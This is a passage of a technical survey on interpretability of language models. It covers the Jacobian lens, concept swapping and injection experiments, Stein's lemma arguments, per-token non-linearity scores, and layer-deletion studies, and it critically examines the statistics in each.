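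A stricter test would check the matrices' predictions about the original prompt. If a matrix attributes most of a prediction to one direction in the embedding of "bridge", then removing that direction should change the output by about the predicted amount. In the gated unit, the matrix with the Swish branch fixed would fail this test, because it predicts that setting $x_1$ to zero has no effect, when doing so actually reduces the output from 5.28 to 0. The ordinary Jacobian would also fail. It predicts a drop of 6.54, which is wrong because setting $x_1$ to zero is not a small change.

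## Averaging derivatives over many inputs: the Jacobian lens

A matrix computed for one prompt, such as Golden's detached Jacobian, has to be recomputed for the next. Averaging the Jacobians of many prompts gives a single matrix per layer. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic did this in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They call the resulting readout the Jacobian lens, and their experiments suggest that it finds directions Claude models use in multi-step reasoning.

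### One matrix per layer

A small change to the hidden state at position $t$ after layer $\ell$ shifts the last-layer states at that position and at every later position $t'$. Each of these effects has its own Jacobian, and the lens averages them all:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{last},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

The average covers 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, from text that resembles pretraining data. A prompt of that length contains 8,256 pairs of positions. To read a hidden state, one multiplies it by this matrix and applies the model's own output step:

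$$\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell\, h_\ell))$$

Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity gives the logit lens. The tuned lens instead uses a matrix trained on the model's predictions, whereas the Jacobian lens needs only derivatives.

The final normalisation divides every token's score by the same number, so the ranking of tokens depends on one inner product per token. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes it as

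$$\langle d_\ell(w),\, h_\ell\rangle, \qquad d_\ell(w) = J_\ell^\top\, \Gamma^\top u_w$$

where $u_w$ is the row of the unembedding matrix for token $w$ and $\Gamma$ contains the learned weights of the normalisation. The further a hidden state extends along $d_\ell(w)$, the higher $w$ ranks. Since each direction belongs to a single token, a word that the vocabulary splits up, such as "blackmail", appears only as a fragment ("black").

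The lens multiplies a Jacobian by a whole hidden state and adds no constant, so its readout need not match the model's prediction. In most layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, it matched the output probabilities less well than even the logit lens. But it was better than both the logit lens and the tuned lens at showing unstated intermediate concepts, and averaging the Jacobian over only ten prompts was enough for that.

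The earlier example, in which the later layers compute $ab$ and ignore a coordinate $c$ that usually equals $ab$, helps to explain this combination. A regression relies on $c$, but the average Jacobian leaves it out because the derivative with respect to $c$ is always zero. The average Jacobian also misses the real dependence on $a$ and $b$. The derivative with respect to $a$ is $b$, which is 1 as often as it is −1, so it averages to zero, and the same is true of the derivative with respect to $b$.

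### Swapping and injecting concepts

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether models use the lens directions by swapping one concept for another in a hidden state. They measured how strongly the state contained each concept's direction, exchanged the two strengths and left the rest of the state unchanged. If the directions were the first two coordinate axes, the state (5, 1, 7) would become (1, 5, 7).

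For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" and "ant" changed the model's top answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts that needed an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the matching answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models tested, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

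Swapping the intermediate concepts might also work because the direction for "spider" happens to contain some of the direction for "8". If so, swapping the answers directly should take effect at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, the swap of intermediate concepts took effect about 17 percent earlier, which is good evidence that the model computes the answer from the intermediate concept. Researchers outside Anthropic have reproduced findings from the paper on Qwen 3.6 27B, using a lens averaged over 25 prompts. On some of their prompts, the two kinds of swap worked about equally well, so overlap between the directions may still explain the effect for some questions.

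Another test applied the same swap to several questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the answers about the country's capital, language and continent to Beijing, Chinese and Asia. Of 192 swaps involving countries, months, animals and number words, 76 produced the matching answer, and 101 did when the swap was made at double strength. Most failures occurred where the original concept was weak in the lens.

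The successful swaps are evidence that the layers after the swap are far from linear. In an affine map, the same change in the input produces the same change in the output, whatever the rest of the input contains. Here, nearly the same change favoured "Beijing" after one question and "Asia" after another. With the averaged matrix, by contrast, adding the direction for "China" to a state raises the lens score of "China" whatever the question. Averaging removes much of what depends on the question and keeps what many contexts have in common, which is a greater tendency to produce the word at some point.

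In the injection experiments, Gurnee and colleagues added one direction instead of exchanging two. They told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and asked what it detected. Without an injection, if the reply began with a claim to have detected something, the model's most likely next word was "elephant". When they added the direction for "lightning" to the hidden states of the user's message, the model reported lightning instead, without having said the word earlier in its reply. In most trials with other concepts, it also named the injected concept.

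This result follows partly from the method, which selects directions for their effect on later words. The timing is more informative, because a direction that simply forced the model to output "lightning" would have taken effect before the relevant point in the reply.

### A small share of the variance

The vocabulary has more tokens than a hidden state has coordinates, so combinations of the lens directions can produce practically any state. The share of variance they explain is therefore meaningful only if there is a limit on how many are used. Gurnee and colleagues approximated each state by a sum of about 25 lens directions with positive strengths, and called the set of such sums the J-space. In the layers where the readouts made sense, these sums explained at most 10% of the variance beyond what the same number of random directions explained.

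This small part had a disproportionate effect on the model's answers. For various concepts, Gurnee and colleagues took the average hidden state when the model was about to discuss the concept and subtracted the average for other concepts. They split the resulting vector into a part made of lens directions, which held a median of 6 to 7% of the variance, and a remainder, then scaled both to the same length. When they asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of, say, a sport and then name it, swapping the lens part for another concept's brought the new concept into the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 5%.

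The contrast was smaller for questions with an unstated intermediate step. Swapping the first part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, and swapping the remainder did so in 28%. Holding the relevant lens directions at their original strengths during the swap reduced the 28% to 6%, so most of the remainder's effect came from changes that later layers made along those directions.

A linear map that missed a part with 6% of the variance completely could still have a linearity score of 0.94.

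### Removing the strongest directions

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active lens directions at every position across a band of layers in Sonnet 4.5. They kept the directions for tokens the model was already likely to output, so that the removal would affect the model's reasoning more than its output. At the heaviest setting, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero, although the model still wrote fluent text. Its scores on MMLU, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage stayed close to normal. Its performance on translation, summarisation and sonnet writing fell well below that of an unmodified Haiku 4.5. Performance on mathematics word problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps than when it had to answer at once.

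The experiment removed only ten directions per position and left some of the strongest in place, although Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes it as deleting the J-space entirely. The result is good evidence that multi-step reasoning depends on a few lens directions, but weaker evidence that the unaffected tasks need none of them.

A more targeted swap supports the same division between tasks. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the hidden states of the question that followed. The model then named French as the language and Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in it. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. The model must also represent the language in some way that the lens does not show.

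Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to a global workspace, which one neuroscience theory describes as a small store of information that many parts of the brain can use at once. They take no position on whether models have subjective experience. The swap and ablation results do not depend on this comparison.

### When the average derivative is the regression slope

The average Jacobian and a least-squares fit each summarise a non-linear function with one matrix. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue that the two are closely related and that the Jacobian lens approximates the best linear prediction of the model's future states. Their argument relies on Stein's lemma, a result about normally distributed inputs.

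The proof for a single input is short. Let $h$ have a standard normal distribution, with mean 0, variance 1 and density $\varphi$. The slope of this density is $\varphi'(h) = -h\,\varphi(h)$. Integration by parts then gives

$$\mathbb{E}[f'(h)] = \int f'(h)\,\varphi(h)\,dh = -\int f(h)\,\varphi'(h)\,dh = \int h\,f(h)\,\varphi(h)\,dh = \mathbb{E}[h\,f(h)]$$

provided that $f$ does not grow so fast that the boundary terms matter. The regression slope is the covariance of $h$ and $f(h)$ divided by the variance of $h$, which here is also $\mathbb{E}[h\,f(h)]$. The average derivative and the regression slope are therefore equal. For Gaussian vectors, the corresponding result is

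$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \mathrm{Cov}(f(h), h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

and the right-hand side is the least-squares matrix.

For example, if $h$ has a standard normal distribution and $f(h) = h^3$, the derivative $3h^2$ averages 3 because $h^2$ averages 1. The regression slope is the average of $h \cdot h^3 = h^4$, which is also 3.

Now suppose $h$ is either 1 or −1 with equal probability, so its mean is still 0 and its variance is still 1. At these two points $h^3$ equals $h$, so a regression line with slope 1 fits perfectly. But the derivative of $h^3$ is 3 at both points, so the average derivative is 3.

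| Distribution of $h$ | Regression slope | R² of the regression | Average derivative | R² with the average derivative as slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard normal | 3 | 0.6 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 1 or −1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | −3 |

In the first row, the two slopes agree exactly, but the line leaves 40% of the variance unexplained, so the lemma does not imply linearity. In the second row, the average derivative correctly describes small changes at both points but predicts the outputs less accurately than their mean does.

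Yan and colleagues also give an exact formula for the difference when inputs are not Gaussian. With $W$ as the least-squares matrix,

$$W - \mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(h) - \mathbb{E}[f(h)])\; r(h)^\top\bigr]$$

where $r(h)$ measures how the slope of the log density at $h$ departs from that of a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance. The difference is zero for Gaussian inputs whatever the function. It is also zero for an affine function whatever the inputs, so it can arise only when the inputs are non-Gaussian and the function is non-linear.

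In Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues found that the errors from non-linearity and from non-Gaussian inputs both shrank towards the output. They use this to explain why readouts from early layers make little sense. But their formula for the total error adds the squared prediction error of the best affine map to the squared size of the difference between the two matrices. This is correct only if the input coordinates are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. Otherwise the formula has to weight that difference by the input covariance, which matters a great deal when one direction accounts for most of the variance.

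A second obstacle would remain even if every hidden state were Gaussian. Gurnee and colleagues, who use Stein's lemma to motivate a related method, note that the model's output depends on more than the hidden state $h$. Suppose the output copies a number $c$ from another token, and $h$ and $c$ are jointly Gaussian with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Regressing the output on $h$ alone gives a slope of 0.8, but the derivative with respect to $h$ is 0 because changing $h$ while $c$ stays the same has no effect.

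This gap is useful to interpretability researchers because the derivative leaves out whatever is merely correlated with a state. That is probably one reason the Jacobian lens shows intermediate steps that the tuned lens skips, and treating the Jacobian lens as an approximate regression obscures it.

### Which effects survive averaging

In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (October 2026), Ostrow, Qian and colleagues reject the argument from Stein's lemma because hidden states, with their outlier dimensions, are far from Gaussian.

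They also point out that an average Jacobian may not behave like any of the Jacobians in it. For the rule $(x, y) \to (x, |y|)$, neither of the two Jacobians erases the second coordinate, but their average does if both halves of the plane are equally common. Ostrow and colleagues looked for such differences in four open models with between 2 and 14 billion parameters. For each model they computed 768 Jacobians from the middle layer to the last, and the average looks different from the individual matrices in plots of the singular values and directions. The comparison is only visual, so it does not measure how much the difference affects a readout.

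Their own account starts from a push along some direction $v$ and breaks its average effect into three factors. The first, $a$, is the average size of the effect over all contexts and later positions. The second, lag coherence ($\rho_\tau$), is the fraction of that size that remains after averaging over positions within each context. The third, context coherence ($\rho_c$), is the fraction of the remainder that survives averaging over contexts. Multiplying them gives the effect of the average Jacobian:

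$$\lVert J v\rVert = a \cdot \rho_\tau \cdot \rho_c$$

For example, suppose a push changes an output coordinate by 6 and then 2 at the next two positions in one context, and by 2 and then −6 in another. The average size of these changes is 4. Averaging over positions within each context gives 4 and −2, whose average size is 3, so the lag coherence is 3/4. Averaging those two values over contexts gives 1, so the context coherence is 1/3. The average Jacobian therefore shows an effect of 1, although each individual change had a size of at least 2.

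The directions that dominate the average Jacobian thus have effects that are large, steady across positions and consistent across contexts. This fits several of Anthropic's results. When Sonnet 4.5 copied a sentence about a painting while instructed to concentrate on citrus fruits, the lens showed "orange" in the middle of the word "crookedly". An instruction that stays relevant throughout a sentence should have a steadier effect than the spelling of one word. Anthropic also found that the FFNs of the middle layers amplified lens directions about ten times as strongly as random directions.

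The account also explains how directions with little variance can be important. A Jacobian describes what would happen if a state moved along a direction, whether or not states often move that way. Ostrow and colleagues prove that the directions an average Jacobian selects can hold an arbitrarily small or large share of the variance. The theory is therefore consistent with Anthropic's figure of at most 10%, but it would be equally consistent with 90%.

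The product formula follows from the definitions, so it holds for any model, but the claim that the coherences predict which concepts the lens finds needs testing. Ostrow and colleagues tested it only on toy models, two-layer transformers trained on sequences generated by three hidden variables. In separate experiments, the variables differed in how long they persisted, how fast they changed from one position to the next, or how often an extra signal reversed their meaning. The lens ranked them in the predicted order with few exceptions. For example, in the experiments on speed of change, the order was right in every training run at the first layer tested and in all but one at the second.

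A large language model is harder to describe this way, partly because pairs of positions contribute very unequally. In Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues found that a small fraction of pairs accounted for most of the squared size of the Jacobians. In many of these pairs, a token affected its own last-layer state or that of a neighbouring token. Others involved a few tokens that affected many later tokens or were affected by many earlier ones.

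Yan and colleagues then rebuilt the lens from selected pairs and counted the combinations of layer and position where a known intermediate concept reached the top ten. The table shows the average count over six sets of prompts and the count for the multi-step questions alone.

| Pairs in the average | All six sets | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| all | 18.7 | 16.6 |
| strongest 20% | 22.1 | 16.4 |
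| strongest 1% | 16.5 | 13.3 |
| all except a token's effect on itself | 15.0 | 16.8 |
| only a token's effect on itself | 17.1 | 13.3 |

Leaving out weaker pairs helped on average, but not on the multi-step questions, where the effects on other tokens seem to matter more. The count is also higher for a concept that appears in many places, whether or not the model uses it there. Ostrow and colleagues' version of the lens omits a token's effect on itself, which contributes substantially to the readouts in Qwen3-8B.

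### What a useful average does not reveal

The success of the Jacobian lens implies that some directions have effects similar enough across contexts to remain after averaging. The layers may still be far from linear, and the average may miss most of the effect of even those directions. The France and China swaps worked through effects that differed from question to question, and a fixed matrix cannot represent those.

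Anthropic's paper also contains a direct test in which the layers behave very non-linearly. Gurnee and colleagues took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", followed by a country, and replaced the country's embedding with a mixture of two:

$$(1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\, e_A$$

They raised $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 and measured how far the hidden state had moved along the line from the state for country B to the state for country A. If the layers were affine, the hidden state would have covered a share $\alpha$ of the distance at every depth. It roughly did so in the early layers. From a little over a third of the way through the model, it stayed close to one country's state until $\alpha$ reached some threshold, then switched abruptly to the other's. The pattern held across 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences.

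An average Jacobian can easily miss a switch like this. Ordinary text contains whole country names, whose embeddings lie at the two ends of the line. The derivative is small there, even though going from one end to the other changes the state completely. This could be one reason the lens readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the model, before the switch. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether the lens fails at those depths or the early layers contain nothing to read.

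Comparing the average Jacobian with the individual Jacobians would help show how much the average leaves out. The product $\rho_\tau \rho_c$ is the size of the average effect divided by the average size of the individual effects, but Ostrow and colleagues measured it only in their toy models. If it were close to 1 for the "China" direction in a large language model, one matrix would describe small changes along that direction well in most contexts. A value of 0.1 would mean that nine tenths of the typical effect cancels out in the average, even if the readout's top word is correct.

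## Non-linearity scores for individual tokens

A layer's linearity score can hide differences between tokens. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) give each token its own non-linearity score at every layer. They report that layers tend to act more linearly on tokens whose hidden states reveal a lot about the preceding text, and that the hidden states of punctuation marks and words such as "the" reveal the most.

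### Splitting a layer's error among tokens

The method starts with the matrix $A_\ell$ from the linearity score, fitted to centred and scaled states. A token's score is the length of the error in its own prediction:

$$E_{\ell,i} = \lVert h_{\ell-1,i}\,A_\ell - h_{\ell,i}\rVert$$

where $h_{\ell,i}$ is the state of token $i$ after layer $\ell$. An online demo shows the scores as a heatmap, and the paper suggests that its colours may mark key points in a model's reasoning.

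If the formula uses the same centred and scaled states as the fit, the squared token scores at a layer add up to one minus that layer's linearity score. With a linearity score of 0.99 and 1,000 tokens, the squares add up to 0.01, so a typical token scores about 0.003.

As printed, however, the formula applies the matrix to the original states. If a layer doubles every state, for example, scaling makes its inputs and outputs identical, so the fitted matrix is the identity. Applying this matrix to the original states gives every token an error as large as its input state, even though the layer is exactly linear.

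The software may avoid this problem. The README of the package by Razzhigaev and colleagues lists functions for whole layers and a loader for English Wikipedia, but no function for single tokens. Users of the *LLM-Microscope* demo select a normalisation, so its colours may depend on that choice. The paper does not name the text used to fit the matrices. That text was presumably much longer than the demo's prompts, because a fit to so few tokens would be exact and make every score zero.

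### What else can change the score

A token's score can change a lot while the kind of computation stays the same. Mussabayev and Mussabayev chose the whole-layer score partly because it does not depend on the scale of the states. But that score divides all states by one common number, so the relative differences in length between tokens remain. If one token's state is ten times as long as another's and the matrix's error is 5% of the length of each, the first token's score is ten times as high.

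The first token of a text is an extreme case. In *Transformers Don’t Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Khara and colleagues (2025) found that its hidden state suddenly becomes very long at certain layers of GPT-2 and shrinks again in the last layers. In a version of GPT-2 Medium without normalisation, the first token's state stayed about as long as those of other tokens, but the rate of attention sinks, in which the first token receives a large share of the attention, fell only from about 55% to 45%. The length of a token's state can therefore change a lot while the token's role stays much the same.

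A token's score also depends on the size of its update, because the error in predicting the next state equals the error in predicting the update. If the matrix misses 40% of the update for each of two tokens, and one update is three times as long as the other, the token with the longer update gets three times the score.

The error may also show up at the wrong token. In the first example of the rule $(x, y) \to (x, |y|)$, only one of the four points moves, but the best affine map misses all four points by ½, so a heatmap would show them all in the same colour.

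Rare tokens tend to get larger errors because a least-squares fit gives more weight to what is common in its data. Suppose a layer doubles the states of one kind of token and triples those of another, and that both kinds have states centred on zero with the same spread. If the first kind makes up 90% of the text, the best single factor is 2.1. The errors are then 0.1 times the length of the state for the common kind and 0.9 times for the rare kind, so the rare tokens look nine times as non-linear. If the proportions were reversed, the first kind would look nine times as non-linear instead.

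Finally, outlier dimensions can dominate a token's score just as they dominate R².

Dividing each error by the length of the token's update would correct for much of the effect of long states and large updates, but it would exaggerate errors on tokens that a layer barely changes. To check whether a token's rarity affects its error, one could fit the matrix to a sample in which every kind of token is equally common.

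### How much one token reveals about the text before it

Razzhigaev and colleagues measure context memory separately. They take one token's hidden states from all layers and combine them into a single vector $e_i$ with a small trained network. They then give this vector to a copy of the model and train the copy to reproduce the text before the token. The score is the copy's loss on the true text:

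$$C_i = -\log P(w_1, \dots, w_{i-1} \mid e_i)$$

A low score means the preceding text is easy to rebuild. The training data were small collections such as TinyStories and Tiny-textbooks, and the test data were random fragments of Wikipedia articles. In every OPT, Phi and Llama model that Razzhigaev and colleagues examined, determiners (like "the" and "a") and punctuation had the lowest average loss, and nouns had some of the highest. The researchers suggest that models may use determiners and punctuation, which seem minor, to gather context.

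The measure shows how easily one trained decoder can recover the text, not whether the hidden state contains the information. According to *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025), hidden states almost surely lose no information about the input. If so, a noun's state also contains all the information about the text before it, but in a form that is harder to decode.

A low loss can also come partly from the token itself, since a closing bracket implies an earlier opening one and a full stop usually implies a preceding sentence. Giving the copy only the token's embedding would measure this effect, but the paper reports no such control. The printed formula also sums the loss over all the preceding text, so later tokens would get higher scores unless the software takes an average. Razzhigaev and colleagues caution that the decoder's design and training may affect the results.

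### A weak to moderate correlation

They then averaged each token's non-linearity over all layers and correlated it with the context-memory loss. The correlation was positive in all 13 models, so tokens processed more linearly tended to reveal more context. The square of a correlation is the share of variance that a straight-line relation accounts for.

| Model | Correlation | Shared variance |
|---|---|---|
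| Gemma-2-9b | 0.561 | 31% |
| Gemma-2-2b | 0.515 | 27% |
| OPT-6.7b | 0.482 | 23% |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.410 | 17% |
| OPT-1.3b | 0.406 | 16% |
| OPT-2.7b | 0.401 | 16% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.367 | 13% |
| OPT-13b | 0.359 | 13% |
| Llama-3 8B Instruct | 0.328 | 11% |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.239 | 5.7% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.199 | 4.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.152 | 2.3% |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.050 | 0.25% |

In the median model, the two scores share only 13% of their variance, although the paper calls the correlation strong. In Llama-3 8B, a token's non-linearity barely predicts its context memory. All 13 correlations are statistically significant, but with about 1,500 independent tokens, even a correlation of 0.05 would be. The correlation also differs markedly between Llama-3 8B and its Instruct version, which have the same architecture. Fine-tuning may have changed the relation, or the separately trained decoders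 may differ in quality.

Token frequency could produce much of the correlation. Determiners and punctuation marks are very common, so the fitted matrices should work well on them, and the decoder trains on many examples of them. If rarity correlated at 0.6 with each score and the scores were otherwise unrelated, the two scores would still correlate at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, almost exactly the median. Razzhigaev and colleagues do not control for frequency, position or the length of the states. The results support a tendency that varies a lot between models, but they are not evidence that linear processing helps a model store context.

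### Deleting small words

In another experiment, Razzhigaev and colleagues deleted function words, punctuation or both from the text of two benchmarks, MMLU and BABILong-4k (which hides relevant facts in up to 4,000 tokens of unrelated text). In Llama-3 8B, deleting both lowered accuracy from 43.0% to 35.1% on MMLU and from 38.8% to 30.7% on BABILong. When they instead asked GPT-4o to delete only text that was unnecessary to the meaning, accuracy was 40.3% on MMLU and 36.0% on BABILong. Across four models and five kinds of deletion, accuracy fell in 39 of 40 comparisons.

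This is good evidence that models do worse without these tokens, but it doesn't show whether the layers process them linearly. All layers kept their non-linear components and only the text changed, so the same drop could occur either way.

The results are also weak evidence about context memory, because deleting words removes their own meaning and makes the text unlike what the model saw in training. Deleting the nouns from an exam question would probably do far more damage, even though nouns have some of the worst context-memory scores. To test whether commas store context, one would have to leave them in the text and change their hidden states.

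### Layers that partly cancel each other

The cosine similarity between the updates of adjacent layers also varies by token. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured it over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, adjacent updates pointed partly in opposite directions, with typical average cosines between −0.15 and −0.3. GPT-2 and Phi did not show the effect. In OLMo 7B, it was absent after 5% of training and visible after 21%.

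Patrawala and colleagues count a correction whenever the cosine is below −0.1. In text written by Llama 3.1 8B, which has 31 pairs of adjacent layers, the newline token averaged 12.4 corrections and "sustainability" averaged 7.6. Numbers, dates and punctuation generally had more corrections than content words. Patrawala's team suggests that corrections are more frequent where a token's meaning depends on context.

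Some of these differences reflect position instead. The count rises by about one for every 1,000 tokens of preceding text. "Jul" and "Today" rank near the top for Llama, but both appear once in each of the 100 documents, and neither token's count ever varies. They probably come from a fixed header, so the 100 occurrences of each are effectively one observation. "Write", the first word of every request, is among the 50 highest tokens in Llama and the second lowest in Gemma 2 2B, possibly because less text precedes it in Gemma's prompt.

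A correction can be linear. For example, a layer that halves the second coordinate of every state is linear, and it partly cancels whatever the previous layer added to that coordinate. Punctuation can therefore have both many corrections and a low non-linearity score. Nobody has yet compared the two measures on the same tokens.

Patrawala and colleagues also tested whether the second layer responds to the first. When they scaled up the first layer's update, the second layer's update opposed it more strongly, which is good evidence of a direct response. To find which directions are involved, they computed the Jacobian $J$ of the second layer's update and took the eigenvalues of its symmetric part, $\tfrac12(J + J^\top)$. An eigenvalue of −1 means the layer cancels a small push along that direction. Among the directions most prominent in the first layer's update, many had eigenvalues near −1,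 while others had eigenvalues near 0.5, which means the layer reinforces a push along them.

Patrawala and colleagues describe the directions with eigenvalues near −1 as entirely reversed, but the symmetric part leaves out side effects in other directions. For example, the matrix with rows (−1, 5) and (−5, −1) has a symmetric part with both eigenvalues equal to −1. The full matrix turns a push of (1, 0) into a response of (−1, −5), which cancels the push but adds a larger change along the other axis.

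### Why a large error may cost little

If the next layer cancels part of an update, it may also cancel a matrix's error in approximating that part. A token could then have a high non-linearity score at one layer even though the error has little effect on the model's prediction. Later layers can also amplify a small error, so a token with a low score can have an error that greatly affects the prediction.

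Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, found such amplification when they deleted whole layers. Layer 16 of an OLMo model barely changes the direction of the hidden states, but deleting it lowered accuracy by an average of 66% across ten datasets. They also proved that a transformer can have perfect accuracy with a layer that changes the states' direction arbitrarily little, and zero accuracy without it. Across the middle layers, the correlation between the size of the directional change and the effect of deletion on accuracy was −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo. Deleting a layer is cruder than replacing it with a fitted matrix, but the results show that the size of an error can be an unreliable guide to its effect on accuracy.

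How much an error raises the loss also depends on how certain the prediction is. Suppose only two next tokens are possible and the correct one leads by 6.9 points, which gives it a probability of 99.9%. An error that shortens the lead by 2.3 points raises the loss by only 0.009. If the two tokens were tied, an error that put the correct one 1.1 points behind would raise the loss by 0.69. An error can also lower the loss by raising the correct token's score relative to the other.

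Moreover, the damage may appear at another token. A comma's state helps to predict the next word, but it also affects later tokens through attention. If the comma does store context, a poor approximation could leave the next word unaffected and harm a prediction many words later. This may be one reason token identity hardly predicted how much linear replacement raised the loss in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, which compared losses token by token.

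To measure how a linear approximation at one token affects the model's predictions, researchers would have to replace a layer's output with the matrix's prediction at that token alone, then add up the changes in loss at that token and all later ones. The *LLM-Microscope* demo maps each token's loss without a given layer, but this measures the effect of deleting the layer rather than approximating it. Yoo's replacement experiment, described earlier, comes closer, but Yoo divided each error by the length of the token's state, and the non-linearity score does not.

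## What linearity measurements say about reasoning

In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev and colleagues suggest that the colours of their heatmap may mark key points of reasoning, based on a single example that shows the scores of Llama 3 8B on a logic problem. The idea is plausible because even simple logical operations are non-linear, but they do not test it. Every text produces a heatmap with brighter and darker spots, whether or not it requires reasoning.

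### Testing the suggestion

A test of whether linearity measurements reflect reasoning would need comparison text that uses almost the same words but requires less inference. For example, "Ann is older than Ben. Ben is older than Cal. Is Ann older than Cal?" requires the model to combine two sentences. If the second sentence is changed to "Ann is older than Cal", the model can look up the answer. If scores on the question were higher in the first version, it would be hard to attribute the difference to word choice.

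The test would also have to control for the length of the hidden states and the size of the updates, because both affect the score. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) reports that the tokens with the longest hidden states in Qwen3-8B are mostly content words at layer 20 and mostly words that structure the argument at layer 30. The non-linearity score is not divided by the length of the hidden state, so it could highlight these words even if the matrix had the same relative error everywhere. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) includes suitable baselines for a different measure, which combines the changes in hidden states across layers and tokens. These include the length of the response and the average size of the changes. The test should likewise check whether the non-linearity score predicts more than the size of the update does.

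Finally, researchers would have to intervene on the model, because a correlation can suggest a convincing but wrong explanation. For example, the gates in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* seemed to single out function words until further tests contradicted that reading.

### A decisive step with a score of 0.9975

A layer can have a linearity score close to 1 and still carry out the step that determines the answer. Suppose the hidden state contains two independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, recording two people's answers to a yes-or-no question. To tell whether the people disagreed, the model has to compute the exclusive-or of the bits, which is 1 when they differ and 0 otherwise. One layer computes it and writes it into an empty coordinate, as +1 for disagreement and −1 for agreement.

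| First bit | Second bit | Exclusive-or | Update | Best affine prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | +1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The update averages 0 whether the first bit is 0 or 1, and the same is true of the second bit. Neither bit therefore correlates with the update, so the best slopes are zero. If the rest of the hidden state is unrelated to the two bits, no affine map can predict any of the update.

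Now let the input states have a total variance of 399. The update adds 1, which gives the output states a total variance of 400. The norm of the update is then $\sqrt{1/400}$, or 5% of the output's norm, and the linearity score is

$$1 - \frac{1}{400} = 0.9975$$

If the later layers use only the new coordinate, the original model always answers correctly. Replacing the layer with the best matrix makes the coordinate always 0, so accuracy falls from 100% to chance, which is 50%.

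The update linearity score of this layer is 0, which at least shows that the layer does something non-linear. But if the layer also wrote something linear with a variance of 24, a matrix would predict 24 of the 25 units of variance in the update, and the score would be 0.96, even though the answer would still depend entirely on the one unit the matrix can't predict.

The exclusive-or layer is an invented example, but real models also depend on directions with little variance. Salfati found this by projecting GPT-2's hidden states onto the directions with the most variance.

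### Large errors without reasoning

Normalisation alone can produce a large non-linear error. Suppose a layer scales a copy of each state to length 10 and adds it to the original. One state in a thousand has length 100, the rest have length 10, and the directions of both groups are spread evenly. The layer turns a length of 10 into 20 and a length of 100 into 110. The best-fitting matrix multiplies every state by about 1.92, which gives lengths of 19.2 and 192. The error is about 0.8 for a state of length 10 and 82 for a state of length 100.

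A heatmap would show the long token as a hundred times as non-linear as the other, though the layer did the same thing to both. The exclusive-or layer's error of 1 would be almost invisible beside it. Rare tokens also tend to have larger errors, and logic puzzles often contain unusual names and symbols, so a bright spot on one of them may reflect its rarity.

### Reasoning after layers are removed

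Several studies have measured reasoning after deleting whole layers. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) deleted runs of layers whose input and output states pointed in similar directions, then briefly fine-tuned the models. In the Llama 2 family, accuracy on MMLU stayed nearly flat until 45 to 55% of the layers had been deleted. But on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama 2 70B's accuracy fell as soon as they deleted any layers.

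The deeper layers might matter for reasoning, or they might matter whenever a model has to write many tokens before answering. To separate these explanations, Gromov and colleagues had the model write out its reasoning on MMLU. Accuracy again stayed fairly flat, which they took as initial evidence for the first explanation. However, writing out its reasoning did not help even the intact model, which scored only about 43% this way and about 69% when it answered directly. The result is therefore limited evidence about tasks where written reasoning does help. Accuracy also fell immediately on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test in which the model picks a plausible continuation of a short text, though this task requires neither a long answer nor much step-by-step reasoning.

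Later studies used models that write out long solutions. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) tested how removing layers affects test-time scaling, the improvement a model gets from more computation when it answers, for example by reasoning for longer. They allowed two models between 512 and 8,192 tokens of thinking on difficult mathematics and science questions. Removing one layer from s1.1-7B greatly reduced the benefit of longer thinking. Qwen3-8B kept most of the benefit after losing one layer, but not after losing two or three.

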